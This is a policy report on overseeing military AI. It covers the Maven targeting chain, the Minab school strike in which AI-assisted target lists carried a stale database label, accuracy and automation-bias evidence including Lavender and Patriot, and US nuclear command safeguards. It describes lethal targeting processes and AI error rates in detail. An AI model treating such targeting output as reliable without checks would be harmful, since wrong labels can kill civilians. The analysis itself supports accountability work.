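# Permanent or temporary: who should oversee military AI in command, intelligence and targeting

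## What does military AI do, and what makes its overseer permanent or temporary?

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgment, such as picking out a vehicle in a satellite image or proposing which gun should fire at it. Much of it runs on the computers of headquarters staff rather than on weapons. As armed forces have come to rely on it, people have increasingly disagreed about who should oversee it. Some want oversight as strict and lasting as that of nuclear weapons, while others think temporary teams cope better with a technology that changes every few months. Oversight here means checking a system and the people who run it from outside, with the right to inspect, question and, in the strongest form, stop them. Most of the examples are American because most of the public record is.

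The best documented system is the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that the US military uses to combine intelligence, propose targets and assign strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a temporary team in the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025). According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, "Maven" covers the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in images, while the Maven Smart System is the platform on which staff see the results and act on them. Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at CSIS, described the platform to Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay" on other sources of data. CSIS estimates that the platform has roughly 80,000 users, but the figure is uncertain because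 CSIS extrapolated it from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's own claim about growth.

### One target, from sensor to damage report

Suppose a mobile missile launcher stands at the edge of a town. The steps that follow come from published accounts of Maven and from US targeting doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out that doctrine in six phases, which can overlap: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. For a fleeting target, staff run a faster sequence inside the execution phase: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. AI can have a role in intelligence (finding out what is there), targeting (choosing what to strike and with what) or command (deciding and giving the order).

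The process starts with intelligence, in the form of sensor data. A satellite photographs the town, and Maven combines the image with drone video, radar, signals intercepts and documents. The installation at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. At this stage, Maven mostly saves labour. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data.

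The next step, detection, is also intelligence work. A computer-vision model scans the image and draws a yellow box around the launcher. At the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that developed much of the system through exercises, algorithms look for launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships. The whole staff sees the detections live in Maven, as the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes, so the artillery's intelligence officer may see the box as soon as the imagery analyst does.

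An analyst then validates the label, for example by checking whether the object is a launcher or a fuel truck. In the doctrine, "validation" means a different, later check, in which a board or similar body confirms that a target meets the commander's criteria and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A statement that humans validate every target could refer to either check. Intelligence agencies can also vet a target, which means reviewing whether the staff have understood its function correctly. The doctrine makes vetting optional because vetting every target would strain the agencies, and their answers do not restrict the commander's authority to strike.

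Once the label is confirmed, targeting begins. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* describes a public demonstration in March 2026 in which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, moved a detection into a strike workflow with three mouse clicks. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft, guns or other assets that could hit the launcher, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel before choosing. Under the doctrine, part of this work belongs to the weaponeer, a specialist who calculates which weapon, and how many, would produce the desired effect.

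The role of language models is less clear. Anthropic's Claude has powered Maven's language tools to date, although the Pentagon and the company have since fallen out. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps to synchronise other modules and does not itself recommend targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that commanders use the combined system to generate target lists by type and rank them by strategic importance. The accounts may be compatible, because an interface that sorts thousands of detections on request influences which ones a commander reads first, even if it does not recommend targets.

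Legal and collateral-damage review is part of targeting, though it produces advice to command. Staff compare the launcher's position with the no-strike list, which names protected places such as hospitals and schools. A certified estimator works out the likely harm to civilians and their property. A military lawyer advises the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement. The doctrine forbids anyone to decide by numbers alone, and targets above a set level of expected collateral damage go up to the secretary of defense or the president. In British doctrine, as a commentary in War on the Rocks explains, a legal adviser answers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser answers whether it should.

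Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches a circle around a proposed target for civilian buildings. The search always includes the no-strike list, which can be out of date. Users choose the radius, the other data sets and how many times the check runs. A clean result therefore means only that the data sets searched showed no civilian buildings within that radius. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that, according to press reports, the Pentagon is also using AI to evaluate whether targeting is legal.

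The commander then decides, which is the command function. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Once a human in the Army has approved, Maven sends the target data and the fire order straight to the system that controls the artillery (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026). This step automates an order and involves no judgment about whether to give it. Planned air strikes go through a 72-hour tasking cycle, and planners have done much of the coordination in spreadsheets and slides. *Beyond Targeting*, the same paper, found no AI tool in open reporting that manages the whole cycle.

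After the strike, the work returns to intelligence. Sensors collect new data on the site, and staff assess the damage to the target, the performance of the weapon and any harm to civilians, then recommend whether to attack again. Maven stores these assessments and can review damage reports. If the supposed launcher was actually a fuel truck, this is the last stage of the cycle where staff are likely to notice the error.

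An exercise reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) shows the appeal of military AI. Using Maven, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. The comparison is about efficiency and doesn't show how often either group was wrong.

The chain contains many checks, but the people who make them all work for, advise or outrank the commander, so no check comes from outside the chain.

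### Why rules for autonomous weapons can miss decision support

Probasco classes Maven as a decision-support system, which is software that sorts data and proposes targets or plans while a human gives the order. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The Patriot and Aegis air defences have worked in roughly this way since the 1980s, engaging incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves when operators switch on the automatic mode.

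Rules for autonomous weapons apply to the weapon itself. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on the subject requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. In the launcher case, the gun that fires is an ordinary one that does not select targets, the software that picked the launcher out of thousands of objects is not a weapon, and an officer pressed "approve". On a narrow reading, this complies with the directive whether the officer studied the target for an hour or for ten seconds.

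"The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human-rights hearing in September 2026. She doubted that a person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics and also testified, wanted to move the debate away from degrees of autonomy altogether. He would ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Judged by those questions, a system that recommends targets belongs in the same category as an autonomous drone.

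The law of war, the rules of engagement and the targeting doctrine apply to a strike whatever software proposed it. But they govern the people and the strike, and do not establish how well a detection model works in fog. The doctrine also lets commanders depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it. The War on the Rocks commentary adds that a judgment built into a process is much harder to regulate than a physical weapon, which a government can ban or restrict. Software can narrow the options before the commander sees any of them. An overseer of decision support would therefore need records that a weapons inspector could do without, such as which data the system searched, how long the analyst looked, and how often staff rejected a suggestion.

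### Running, assuring and overseeing

People tend to use one label for three jobs around such a system. Running it means buying the software, connecting the data, training the users and keeping it working. Assuring it means producing tests and evidence that it does what its makers claim under stated conditions, and that its ways of failing are known. Overseeing it means checking, from outside, both the system and the people who run and assure it.

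An episode that Probasco recounts shows how running a system well differs from assuring and overseeing it. Soldiers noticed that a detection algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, told the developers, and got a better version quickly because the two groups worked together in 90-day cycles. Assurance would have meant providing evidence, before anyone relied on the algorithm, of how far its accuracy fell under cloud or snow. Oversight would have meant giving an outsider the power to demand that evidence and to keep the algorithm out of use in snow until it arrived. Running a system well can make assurance and oversight look unnecessary, because the faults that users notice get fixed and the ones they miss go unreported.

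Official language blurs the difference between managing a military AI system and overseeing it. DefenseScoop reports that a Pentagon memo of March 2026 moved Maven's "system administration, oversight, support activities" into a single program office at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office. CSIS also writes of "oversight" of Maven changing hands when it describes which office manages the system. An office whose task is to spread a system across the armed forces has little reason to halt it.

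The same memo set Maven on course to become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget. That status brings steadier funding. The memo also included commitments to rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability, and if the testing happens, assurance improves. But the status doesn't make oversight as lasting as the system, so the programme can easily outlive the bodies set up to question it.

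### Five tests of permanence

Judging whether an overseer is permanent is harder than its founding document suggests. The five tests used here are this report's own, and no law or doctrine sets them out together.

1. Legal basis. Who has to agree before the body disappears? A statute needs an act of Congress to undo it. A directive, which is a standing internal order, lasts until the Pentagon's leaders rewrite it. A memo lasts until its author or a successor signs another one.
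2. End date. Does a sunset clause, which closes a body on a set day unless someone renews it, or the completion of a task bring the work to an end? A body without an end date may still exist at the pleasure of one official.
3. Protected money. Does the body have its own funds, which the people it oversees cannot cut or redirect?
4. Staff and leadership. Do qualified people with the right security clearances fill the posts, under a head whom the overseen cannot remove?
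5. The right to see and stop. Can the body obtain logs, data and test results without asking a favour, and can it halt a system's use?

The last test measures the strength of oversight rather than its duration. It belongs here because a body that has lost its access can keep its name, budget and staff for years without providing oversight. The results should not be added up into a score, since failure on one test can cancel success on the other four.

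Two invented bodies show how the tests work. Both review targeting software.

| Test | Targeting Review Cell | Office of Algorithm Review |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A memo from the deputy secretary of defense | An act of Congress |
| End date | None stated, but the deputy secretary can close it on any day | None |
| Protected money | None; it lives on the deputy secretary's office budget | The law authorises $20 million a year; Congress has provided $1 million |
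| Staff and leadership | 25 people on loan and a full-time head | 3 of 40 posts filled, under an acting director |
| Right to see and stop | Reads the system's logs daily and can suspend a model for 72 hours | May demand any record and halt any system, but nobody on the staff has clearance to open the logs |

The founding documents make the Office permanent and the Cell temporary, but for now the Cell is far more likely to catch a faulty model. A new deputy secretary could close the Cell by signing one page, and its 25 people would return to their old jobs, taking what they have learned with them. The Office is almost useless now, but it is the better choice over ten years because its powers remain in law and it needs only money, people and clearances to recover.

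An Office without staff is plausible. US law requires the Pentagon to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a hub for analysis and training on civilian harm. An unnamed defense official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the administration wanted to close it but needed Congress to change the law. Military Times reports that an inspector general's review of the wider civilian-harm programme, released in May 2026, found that staff had left or moved to other work. The centre resembles the Office only in its staffing, because it has no power to stop a strike or a system.

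The invented pair also shows that how strict oversight should be and how long it should last are separate questions, though people often argue them as one. Any level of strictness can go with any duration. The Cell is fairly strict but temporary, while a standing office that could only publish an annual report would be permanent but mild.

How strict the checks should be depends on how much time they take and whether the errors they catch justify the delay. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who led air operations over Afghanistan, recalls planners telling him in 2015 that a target in Syria could take more than 45 days to approve. He expects a war with China to produce thousands of targets a day or more. Lauren Spink, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, sees a tension between working at that speed and thoroughly checking who lives near a target. The War on the Rocks commentary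 argues that the trade-off may not be fixed, and proposes using AI to challenge targeting recommendations as fast as other software makes them. The AI used for this would need assurance of its own.

Whether the overseer should be permanent or temporary largely depends on which part of the work is expected to change. Maven's developers planned in 90-day cycles, which favours a team that an official can assemble quickly and rebuild when the technology changes. The process around the software changes far more slowly. The 72-hour air tasking timeline dates from the Vietnam War, and the 2018 doctrine kept it. A body that checks how people identify, approve and record a strike would have decades of practice to learn from and some reason to remain when the next system arrives.

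## What errors could an overseer catch?

An overseer can catch a targeting error before the armed forces field a system, while they are using it, or after a strike goes wrong. Most errors are much easier to catch at one of these points than at the others. A tester can find a weak detection algorithm in peacetime, but a wrong entry in a target database looks like every other entry until someone compares it with a recent photograph. The largest body of evidence comes from the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, much of it from officials who spoke anonymously.

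### How much did AI do in the Iran campaign?

Accounts of the first 24 hours all give a figure of about 1,000 targets, but they differ on whether it counts targets struck or targets the software proposed. CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, and the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) also reports that more than 1,000 were hit. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) instead says that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. If both descriptions were exact, commanders would have accepted practically everything the software proposed. The number struck has better support, since two accounts give it. There is no public count of how many targets the software proposed or how many the staff rejected.

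"Generate" is also a loose word for what happened. A vision model that picks a launcher out of a satellite image has found something new, but staff also loaded known sites from existing intelligence files into Maven, which helped them sort and rank those sites. At least one of the first day's targets, a school in the town of Minab, came from such a file.

The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, according to Pentagon data that Kane and Chaudhry cite. The number of targets would be lower if forces hit some of them more than once. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They probably use different baselines, and neither comparison measures accuracy.

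Officials have described the AI mainly by how much time it saves. Arab News reports that Admiral Cooper said "a variety of advanced AI tools" cut work from hours or days to seconds, but he did not name any system. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into Minab told the Los Angeles Times that much of the work of preparing target lists used to take staff hours but took several minutes in Maven.

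A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though nobody had to judge each one that quickly because staff had drawn up the opening list beforehand. Reviewing each target for an hour would take about 42 people working around the clock for one day, which a large headquarters could manage. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. At that rate, an hour's review of each target would require 1,000 reviewers working at all times.

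### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Death counts range from 156 to nearly 200. The Iranian authorities gave 168. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records that they reported "at least 110" schoolchildren killed but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120. Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school* reports at least 175 dead, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports nearly 200.

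The lowest figures look the most reliable. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor itemised 156 dead and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Those counts fit a UN fact-finding mission's totals. NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two US strikes that day, 22 of them apparently in the city of Lamerd, which leaves about 156 for Minab. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

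The chain of errors began about ten years before the missile strike. The school building had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school also had a website. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but it wasn't linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts looked at the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database entry.

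That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to update it by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it as "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement is years behind schedule, and the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source. An outside auditor had therefore found the general weakness six years before the strike, but it could only report the problem, and the military went on using the database.

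An overseer with stronger powers could have compared a sample of Iranian entries with recent imagery and blocked outdated ones from a strike list. The work is slow. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical updates alone took more than a year. Such a check therefore has to start well before anyone plans a war.

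There were still several chances to catch the error in February 2026. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff entered the site into Maven under its old label, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials said some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence and relied on it too much. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. An overseer could have exposed this misunderstanding before the war by asking who checks the age of the data, and then asking the users the same question.

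Human review did not catch the error. The Pentagon had heavily cut its staff of civilian-harm specialists, and those who remained did not look at the site. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that Central Command had vetted targets before the campaign, so the vetting either skipped the school or left its label uncorrected.

Whether this was an AI error depends on what the term covers. Kane and Chaudhry, writing in August, judged that the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI failure. Later accounts from inside the inquiry add overreliance on AI as a cause but do not describe Maven misreading an image or inventing a target. The label was wrong long before the software handled it, and a list typed by hand would have contained the same mistake. Maven moved the label from database to strike list faster and left some staff believing that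 there was a check when there was none.

This explanation is provisional, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. In March Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. He submitted his work in April. By October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff they meant to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest, though the timing was not final. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would compel its release. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed a related intelligence review.

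The UN mission, which published first, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It also concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Its findings are not binding, and Shalev reports that the United States did not answer the mission's three letters.

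Palantir moved faster than either inquiry. After the strike, it gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The only evidence that they work comes from an anonymous person familiar with the project, who said the functions had already caught some anomalies. But if the company could build such a check within months, someone with the authority to demand it could have had it before the war.

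### What testing can find before fielding

Faulty detections are easier to test for than stale files, because an examiner can show the software images whose contents are already known. The best-known result comes from the 18th Airborne Corps's 2024 evaluations. Kane and Chaudhry report that Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, so the software made two and a half times as many mistakes. Their article does not give the number of images, the types of object, the weather or how the examiners established the right answers.

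Kane and Chaudhry call these the most recent test data available to the public. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has "improved dramatically" since the corps's exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it gives no accuracy figure. The 60 percent figure should not be applied to Iran, because the software has changed and analysts are supposed to check its labels. The risk to civilians near a target depends on how many wrong labels get past the analysts, which the published percentages do not measure.

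A single accuracy figure can also hide the kind of mistake a system makes. Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute, distinguishes missed threats from false alarms and argues that every system, human or algorithmic, can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. In an invented test with 100 missile launchers and 900 fuel trucks, software that labels everything a truck is right 90 percent of the time but finds no launchers. Software that finds 90 of the launchers but mistakes 90 trucks for launchers also scores 90 percent, and half of the vehicles it proposes to strike are trucks. An overseer would need to know both error rates and who decided on the balance between them.

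A system that has passed its tests can still fail. The Patriot air-defence system had been tested for decades and had human operators at the controls, but during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 its batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry write that the batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, which had conditioned the crews to trust what the system displayed. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that when the system's assumptions stopped holding, the operators had no way to question the sensor data.

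Before the war, testers could have caught this only by deliberately breaking the assumptions, presenting crews with friendly aircraft that looked hostile to the radar and checking whether they noticed. During the war, the first shootdown was a warning. Someone with the power to suspend the automatic mode could have done so before the second, though this would have slowed fire against real missiles.

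Language models are also hard to test because their makers replace them so often, and results for one version may not hold for the next. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for adopting leading models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which language models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The questions were general, so the range does not predict how a model would handle military data, but it gives testers a reason to look for invented facts as well as misread images. According to Military Times, Joseph Chapa told the September hearing that small changes in the input to statistical AI can produce substantially different outputs, so a few successful demonstrations prove little.

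### When approval stops being a check

Once a system is in use, the main safeguard is the person who approves its proposals. Automation bias weakens that safeguard, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have reason to doubt it.

According to a +972 Magazine investigation that Kane and Chaudhry summarise, an Israeli system called Lavender flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that it was wrong about 10 percent of the time, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes aspects of this reporting.

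If the figures are right, reviewing all 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one person. An error rate of 10 percent would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The number killed by mistake would depend on how many of the 37,000 Israel attacked and how many mistakes the reviewers caught. Spending an hour on each person instead would take about 220 people a month. An army at war could find 220 people, so the length of the review was largely a choice.

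On this account, the officers already had an estimate of the error rate, so the overseer's task would have been to decide, before anyone used the list, whether 10 percent was acceptable for a decision to kill. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, raised a similar issue at the September hearing. He said that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine is working within a framework that humans defined.

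Reviewers also have less time for each target when output grows and their number does not. Arab News reports that Israeli analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. A full year at 100 a day would produce about 730 times as many targets as before.

Kane and Chaudhry say that automation bias is well documented in research on human-machine teams. They expect language models to make it worse, because people tend to defer to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. None of the cases discussed here isolates the bias, though the Patriot crews, the Lavender reviewers and some of the staff at Central Command all seem to fit it. The Patriot crews lacked the means to question their displays, the Lavender reviewers had very little time, and the staff at Central Command may simply have misunderstood what Maven did. Better displays would address the first problem,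 more time the second, and better training the third. An overseer could tell these problems apart in an exercise by planting known errors among real proposals, varying the time allowed, and counting how many errors the staff catch.

Santoro concludes that last-minute human override is the least trustworthy way to fix a system's errors in combat. He would set the balance of risks at the design stage and have operators watch for signs that the whole system is drifting. He offers no data, and much of his argument depends on the premise that an operator under fire has no more information than the machine. That premise fits the Patriot crews but not Minab, where an analyst's remark, newer images and a public website all contradicted the label. Anyone with an hour and permission to check sources beyond the screen had a fair chance of finding the mistake.

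The September hearing opened with a similar example. In Kirkuk in 2004, Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic on one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Santoro answers that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a person, designers can in principle build them into a model, and Palantir's new checks are a step in that direction. Until a model includes those cues, reviewers add most when they can draw on information the software did not use. An overseer can check for that by looking at what a reviewer's screen shows and how long the reviewer spends away from it.

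### How often was the AI right?

No public record shows how often the AI was right in Iran. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications were correct. Outsiders cannot verify this claim because the programme is classified, but nothing the Pentagon has released contradicts it. Feldstein also asked at the hearing how far the Pentagon was "verifying the target accuracy of all these 1000s of strikes".

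He would not find an answer in the existing reports. The Pentagon must report to Congress each year on civilian casualties, but the law does not specifically require it to state whether AI contributed to an incident. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA asked for that addition. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in a letter whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The government has not disclosed the answer, and the public knows about the software's part in the strike only from officials who talked to reporters.

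The known cases do not give an error rate, because they came to light when people died and somebody investigated. A missile that destroys an empty warehouse wrongly labelled as a depot may never attract attention, so one school hit among 13,000 strikes does not mean one mistake in 13,000. The cases also do not show whether AI made targeting worse. In the mid-2010s, before Maven existed, some US targeting data for places such as Syria was already 10 or 20 years old. Feldstein himself pointed out that AI can help to verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, and strikes prevented in this way would not appear among the known cases.

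Investigators could estimate the share of misidentified targets to within about five percentage points by examining a random sample of 400 of the 13,000 strikes. For each strike, they would need to see what the software proposed, what the staff changed and what stood at the site. The sample would have to include strikes that nobody had complained about.

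## How is nuclear command and control overseen?

People who want strict and lasting oversight of military AI often take nuclear weapons as their model, and the American nuclear system is the best documented. It has been built up gradually since 1945. The president alone decides whether to use the weapons. Locks, rules and screening keep everyone else from using them, by accident or on purpose. Several organisations build the weapons, run the warning and communications networks and check the work, but few of them provide independent checks.

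### Who can order a launch

Nuclear command and control is the authority, procedures and people through which the United States uses or withholds its nuclear weapons. Together with its communications, it is called NC3. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) describes nuclear command and control as the exercise of the president's authority, and NC3 as the means of exercising it. NC3 includes missile-warning satellites, radars, airborne command posts and radio links. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to cost $154 billion to sustain and modernise from 2025 to 2034. An auditor can examine a satellite years before anyone needs it, but the president's decision is much harder to check because it could take effect within minutes.

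Only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the president needs nobody's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff helps confirm that the order is genuine and inform the president of its implications, but is not in the chain of command for it. Members of the armed forces have to obey only lawful orders, but doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

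Truman originally claimed the power to order nuclear strikes in order to prevent them. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this power to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when General Leslie Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, replied that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. In July 1948 Truman told his defense secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. That September the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to the president. Once the Soviet Union could attack with little warning, speed became the main argument for leaving it to him. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and some analysts estimate that the president would have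 less than ten minutes to decide.

The rule has a weaker legal basis than its importance suggests. The Congressional Research Service derives it from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, while Knight-Boyle attributes it largely to policy tradition. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) also cites a federal law that lets the president direct civilian agencies to deliver weapons to the armed forces. That law covers custody of the weapons, and presidents have changed the launch rules without changing the law.

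In 1956 Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance authority to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time. For about a decade, standing orders also provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Johnson cut these orders back in 1968, and the last formal grant of advance authority appears to have ended in 1992. Presidents made these changes through secret instructions, so the public learned of them only decades later.

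No overseer can therefore stop the most important decision in the system, the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Several bills introduced in 2025 would limit the president's power to use them first. Supporters of such limits accept that a president under nuclear attack could not consult Congress, but argue that there would be time before a first strike in less extreme circumstances. Others defend the option of a prompt launch because it strengthens deterrence, and point out that the president can always choose to wait. Because this decision rests on one person's judgment, a proposal to oversee AI "like nuclear weapons" can copy strict oversight only from the levels below the president.

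### Always and never

Those layers serve surety, the nuclear term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under authorised control at all times. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and must never detonate under any other circumstances. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls these requirements positive and negative control.

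The requirements conflict. A lock that stops a thief can also stop a loyal crew whose code arrives garbled, and an extra channel for launch orders gives an intruder another way in. Eisenhower accepted a greater risk of unauthorised use partly because the United States could not get orders to its forces quickly. Better communications and warning later made it easier for presidents to take back the authority they had delegated.

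Engineers and officers have dealt with different failures separately. One danger is that someone without authority, such as a thief, an ally's troops or a mutinous crew, gains possession of a weapon. In the 1940s, possession was enough to use a bomb because the bombs had no locks. A permissive action link is a coded switch that prevents a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Missile crews do not keep the unlocking codes, which arrive with the launch order. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) treats coded devices as one of several measures, along with guards, procedures and safety rules, that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. A lock may only delay a thief, who might get past it with enough time and skill.

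An outside inspection helped bring these locks into use. In 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe and found that American guards had little real control over bombs on allied aircraft. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons there. Knight-Boyle reports that missile submarine crews had some technical ability to launch without contact with the national command until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded device to all their missiles.

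Locks do little against a person with legitimate access, so the two-person rule requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong. The rule guards against sabotage and mistakes, but it fails if the two conspire or misunderstand the task in the same way.

Reliability screening reduces that risk by keeping unsuitable people out of nuclear duties. A candidate needs a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of personnel files, proof of professional qualifications and an interview. A certifying official then judges their overall reliability. Supervisors repeat the evaluation periodically, and people who no longer meet the standard lose those duties. The president does not go through equivalent screening.

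Reliable people could still act on a forged order, so the system authenticates messages at both ends. The president reportedly carries a card, the "biscuit", with a code that proves his identity to the command centre. The centre turns his order into a short encrypted message and broadcasts it. Launch crews then compare the codes in the message with those on a sealed card from a locked safe. If the codes match, the crew knows the order is genuine, but not whether it is wise or lawful.

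The launch procedure for land-based missiles is a compromise between ensuring that they always launch when ordered and ensuring that they never launch without authorization. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch requires the votes of two crews, so one crew cannot fire the missiles alone. But if three crews refused a genuine order, the other two could still launch the missiles.

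Codes don't protect against accidents such as lightning strikes or fires, so warheads need other safeguards. A barrier inside the warhead keeps electrical energy away from the parts needed for a nuclear detonation. Two switches, called stronglinks, open a path through the barrier only when they receive particular patterns of electrical pulses. A human must enter one pattern, while the other commonly comes from sensors that recognise the weapon's expected flight path. The warhead also contains weaklinks, components that fail early in a fire or crash and disable the weapon before the stronglinks fail.

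The design standards limit the probability of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. For a stockpile of about 4,000 weapons, the first limit allows roughly a 1 in 250,000 chance that any of them would detonate prematurely during their lifetimes.

Nobody could confirm such odds by trial and error, so engineers combine protections that fail for different reasons. If two protections each fail in one accident out of a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in one accident out of a million. A single fault that disabled both would invalidate this calculation, so designers typically give the two stronglinks different patterns.

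A safe design can become unsafe after years of small changes to aircraft, equipment and staff. Certification addresses this by examining them together. The U.S. Air Force programme covers safety design, the fit between weapon and aircraft, personnel reliability, technical instructions, job qualifications and inspections. Its safety rules remain in force during war, although a commander may depart from a specific rule in an emergency. Certification does not eliminate human error. In 2007, airmen unknowingly flew nuclear missiles out of Minot, North Dakota.

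### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successors

The first institution set up to control nuclear weapons was civilian. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress took the nuclear programme away from the Army and gave it to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission made the weapons and kept custody of them. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, defence officials pressed for military custody, but Truman refused.

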